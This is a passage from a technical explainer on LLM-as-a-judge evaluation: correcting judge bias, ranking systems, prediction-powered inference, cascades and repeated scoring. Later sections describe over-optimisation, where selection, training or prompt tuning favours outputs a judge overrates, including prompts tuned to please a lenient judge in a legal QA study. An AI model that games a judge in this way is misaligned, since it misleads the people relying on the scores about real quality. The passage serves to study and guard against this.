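The labels must also not have been used to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge looks more accurate on those labels than it really is, which makes the correction too small. If the specificity is 0.80 on the tuning labels but really 0.70, the formula corrects the observed 60% to 57% instead of 50%.

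### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed. However many texts such a judge grades, 100 human labels plus its scores are worth no more than 200 human labels alone. The proof has several conditions:

- Every grade is either good or bad.
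- The developer draws the labelled texts at random, and the estimate has no systematic error.
- The judge agrees with the true grade at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds.

A judge that usually agrees with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 10 answers. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten correct ones, so only half of its failing grades are right. The squared correlation between its grades and the truth is then 0.44, which makes 100 labels worth about 180. A judge that passes every answer also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but it saves no labels.

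In tests on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models of 2024 graded the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

The limit is looser when grading is easier than the task. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the model can save up to a factor of four. Checking a summary for a wrong date may well be easier than writing one without errors, especially if the judge has the source article. But the judge is unlikely to have this advantage when the newest model answers research questions that the judge can't solve.

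### Ranking systems when error rates differ

Error rates that differ between systems can reverse a ranking, as can a bias that favours one system. Suppose 80% of system A's answers are good and 75% of system B's. The judge passes 90% of the good answers from either system, but fails 70% of A's bad answers and only 40% of B's, perhaps because B's bad answers are more fluent. It then passes 78% of A's answers and 82.5% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens B's false lead, giving 80% for A and 87.5% for B. Recovering the true 80% and 75% requires separate error rates for each system.

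Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the result each method gave using the grades of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
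|---|---|---|
| Raw judge grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting the scores with PPI++ put the right model ahead, but the confidence interval still did not contain the true lead.

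The error was harder to spot in mathematics. The two models were almost exactly tied, but the raw grades and the correction using shared error rates both put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded a tie. The difference in J between the models wasn't statistically significant, which might seem to justify using shared error rates.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report whether they corrected the scores, how many labels they used, and whether they had separate labels for each system. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. These figures are more useful than a single agreement rate, which doesn't show whether the judge's error rates differ between systems. Dorner and colleagues calculate that with 85% agreement and no other information, two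 systems' scores must differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that the systems are ranked in the right order.

### Comparing systems with fewer human labels

Prediction-powered inference can estimate the difference between two systems directly. The developer gives both systems the same inputs and replaces each score in the formula with the difference between their scores. Any error that affects both outputs equally then cancels out.

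In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested prediction-powered inference on six sets of machine translations. When they relied only on GEMBA, an LLM-based measure, their 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. With prediction-powered inference, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone. Using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, so it is better to use the same inputs where possible.

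The share of labels saved is again a squared correlation, this time between human and judge score *differences*. A developer comparing two chatbots needs this correlation because a judge can correlate well with people across all texts by recognising hard questions, yet still be poor at choosing between two answers to the same question. In simulations with small labelled samples, the usual significance test found false differences too often, and Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that worked better.

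Removing a known bias can make a judge less accurate, so labels are still needed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for length made a judge worse at finding the best summaries in SummEval, because people also gave longer summaries higher scores. The same adjustment helped on LLMBar, where the better answer isn't the superficially attractive one.

### Sending uncertain texts to a stronger judge

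In a *cascade*, a cheap judge grades everything, and a more expensive judge regrades the items on which the first judge's confidence is low. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades that began with Jev or Perplexity's Decider, the two classifiers that return probabilities, and ended with an LLM judge.

Grading all nine sets of texts cost 6 cents with Jev and 29 to 325 times as much with the LLM judges. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that began with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. That number fell to four when the LLM judges scored all criteria in one call, which made them cheaper.

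Cascades hardly improved accuracy. With fast, inexpensive LLM judges as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, and even that figure is optimistic because the confidence thresholds were chosen on the same texts used to measure the gain. With thresholds chosen on separate texts, the cascades that began with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets in the main experiment. With more expensive models from the same companies, no cascade beat the best single judge of either price class by more than 1.7 points.

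The arithmetic explains why. On texts that the cheap judge passes on, the cascade is exactly as accurate as the expensive judge. It can gain only on the verdicts it keeps:

gain = share of texts where the cheap judge is right and the expensive one wrong − share where the reverse is true,

counting only the kept verdicts. Suppose the cascade keeps 600 of 1,000 verdicts. If Jev alone is right on 30 of these and the LLM judge alone on 20, the gain is 1 point. Since the judges share most of their confident errors, the first number is small. The Decider had a different problem, as it was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets, which left little for an LLM judge to add.

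### Clear criteria and repeated scores

A simpler way to improve a judge is to tell it what matters and average several of its scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 requests from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge must find the one correct response among four. They added one sentence to the prompt for each type of request, such as an instruction to focus on valid reasoning in mathematics. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and they averaged eight scores per response.

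The best result was 85.8% accuracy, 13.5 points above the baseline, at 1.3 times the cost. Part of this gain comes from switching models, because the baseline used a large model that scored each response once and the best result used a smaller, cheaper one. The effects are clearer on a single model, GPT-5.4.

| GPT-5.4 | Accuracy | Cost relative to the baseline | Ties for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
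| One score, general prompt | 71.7% | 1.0 | 20.4% |
| One score, added criterion | 74.7% | about 1.0 | 17.4% |
| Eight scores, general prompt | 81.5% | 5.0 | 4.5% |
| Eight scores, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 | 3.2% |

Ties were counted as errors, which exaggerates the benefit of repeated scoring. Breaking the baseline's ties at random could have raised its accuracy by up to 10 points without any extra scoring, as much as using eight scores did. The extra sentence takes almost no additional computation, so it's worth trying first, though the developer has to know each request's type in advance.

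Lail and Markham also tried sending an answer to the larger model whenever the smaller one's scores for it varied a lot between runs. This did not beat the simpler combination at a similar cost, because the variation only weakly predicted which answers would be wrong. Most of the benefit of repeated scoring came from the first three scores.

### Over-optimisation

Estimation and ranking do not change the graded texts. But when a developer selects or trains for a high score, the process also favours texts that the judge overrates, so the score rises faster than quality, which is called *over-optimisation*.

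Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points across responses. The highest-scoring of ten responses will appear 22 points better than average but will be only 11 points better. Among 1,000 responses, the highest-scoring will appear 46 points better and be 23 points better. Choosing from more responses still improves quality in this example, but by half as much as the scores suggest.

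Searching more responses for the one the judge scores highest can also make the result worse. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is worthless but has a feature that earns a perfect score. A search over ten responses will pick one of these about 1% of the time, and a search over 1,000 about 63% of the time. Training is riskier than searching because it makes overrated responses more common, so error rates measured before training no longer apply. People who benefit from a high score may also manipulate the judge, so important decisions need a check that those people can't influence.

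### More accurate judging and better training

Zhang and colleagues also trained two small models on their judges' scores, to see whether a more accurate judge trains better models. Training made the higher-scoring answers to each question more likely. The judge gave either a yes/no verdict on each criterion or a rating from 0 to 10.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings matched the reference verdicts less often than yes/no answers did in all four settings. Yet models trained on the ratings did better than those trained on the yes/no answers in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produced fewer ties, which are useless for training. For example, two answers that both mention a side effect get the same yes, even if one explains it much better.

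The evidence is weaker than seven wins out of eight suggests. Most of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs, and the largest gain with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a set of research questions. With both judges included, ratings won only 10 of 16 comparisons, which would often happen by chance. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was from the same model family as the judge, so some of the improvement could reflect preferences that the models share but people don't.

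The order of the judge's output also mattered. Models trained on judges that gave a verdict first and explained it afterwards did best in 12 of 16 settings, and these judges were the most accurate in five of eight. When the explanation comes first, a mistake in it may lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Prompts that ask for reasoning first are common, so the order is worth testing before a long training run.

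The same study used judges to pick the best of several finished answers, with no training. The chosen answer scored 7.8 points higher than a single attempt when the judge had four to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when it had forty. The study found no sign of over-optimisation with up to forty answers, but the grader was also a model, and any errors it shared with the judge would not have shown up in the scores.

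### Tuning prompts to please a judge

Over-optimisation can also occur when software tunes the prompt of the model being graded. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ProTeGi to tune instructions for answering Swiss law exam questions. They tuned one set of prompts with feedback from a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and another with feedback from a strict judge, DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the strict judge's scores, out of 100, on 2,541 new questions.

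| Model answering | Original prompt | Tuned to the strict judge | Tuned to the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 |

When the strict judge did the scoring, prompts tuned to the lenient judge beat those tuned to the strict judge on three of the four models. The lenient judge also gave higher scores to the prompts tuned on its own feedback, for all four models. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to differences in the judges' feedback. The strict judge's criticism led to narrow rules about particular statutes, which looked like memorised exam cases, while the lenient judge's feedback led to general outlines for a legal answer.

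The recommendation to tune with a permissive judge is based on only two judges, which is too few to support it. The two models differ in many ways besides strictness, and each combination had only one optimisation run. No lawyer graded the answers, so nobody knows whether the tuned prompts produced better legal analysis or just answers that both judges scored highly.

Optimising a prompt against several judges instead of one has had mixed results. In *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine signals from several small judge models to select prompt edits, to avoid overfitting to a single evaluator. They report consistent gains on mathematics, reasoning, instruction following and safety. In the legal study, tuning one model's prompt to a group of three judges raised its score by only 1.0 point with the lenient judge and lowered it by 0.8 with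 the strict one. The optimiser used the lowest of the three judges' scores, which may have been a poor signal.

### Checking progress with people

The most direct protection is to have people grade a fresh random sample of outputs at intervals during training or tuning. If the judge's average score rises from 3.5 to 4.3 while the human average rises from 3.4 to 3.6, the judge's overestimate has grown from 0.1 to 0.7, and three quarters of the apparent improvement is false.

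Small samples may not be enough to detect this. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the human improvement of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.28 with two samples of 100, so the developer couldn't be sure that quality had improved. With two samples of 400, the margin falls to 0.14. Having people score the old and new outputs for the same inputs usually narrows it further. The developer should stop, or return to an earlier version, if the judge's scores keep rising but the human scores don't.
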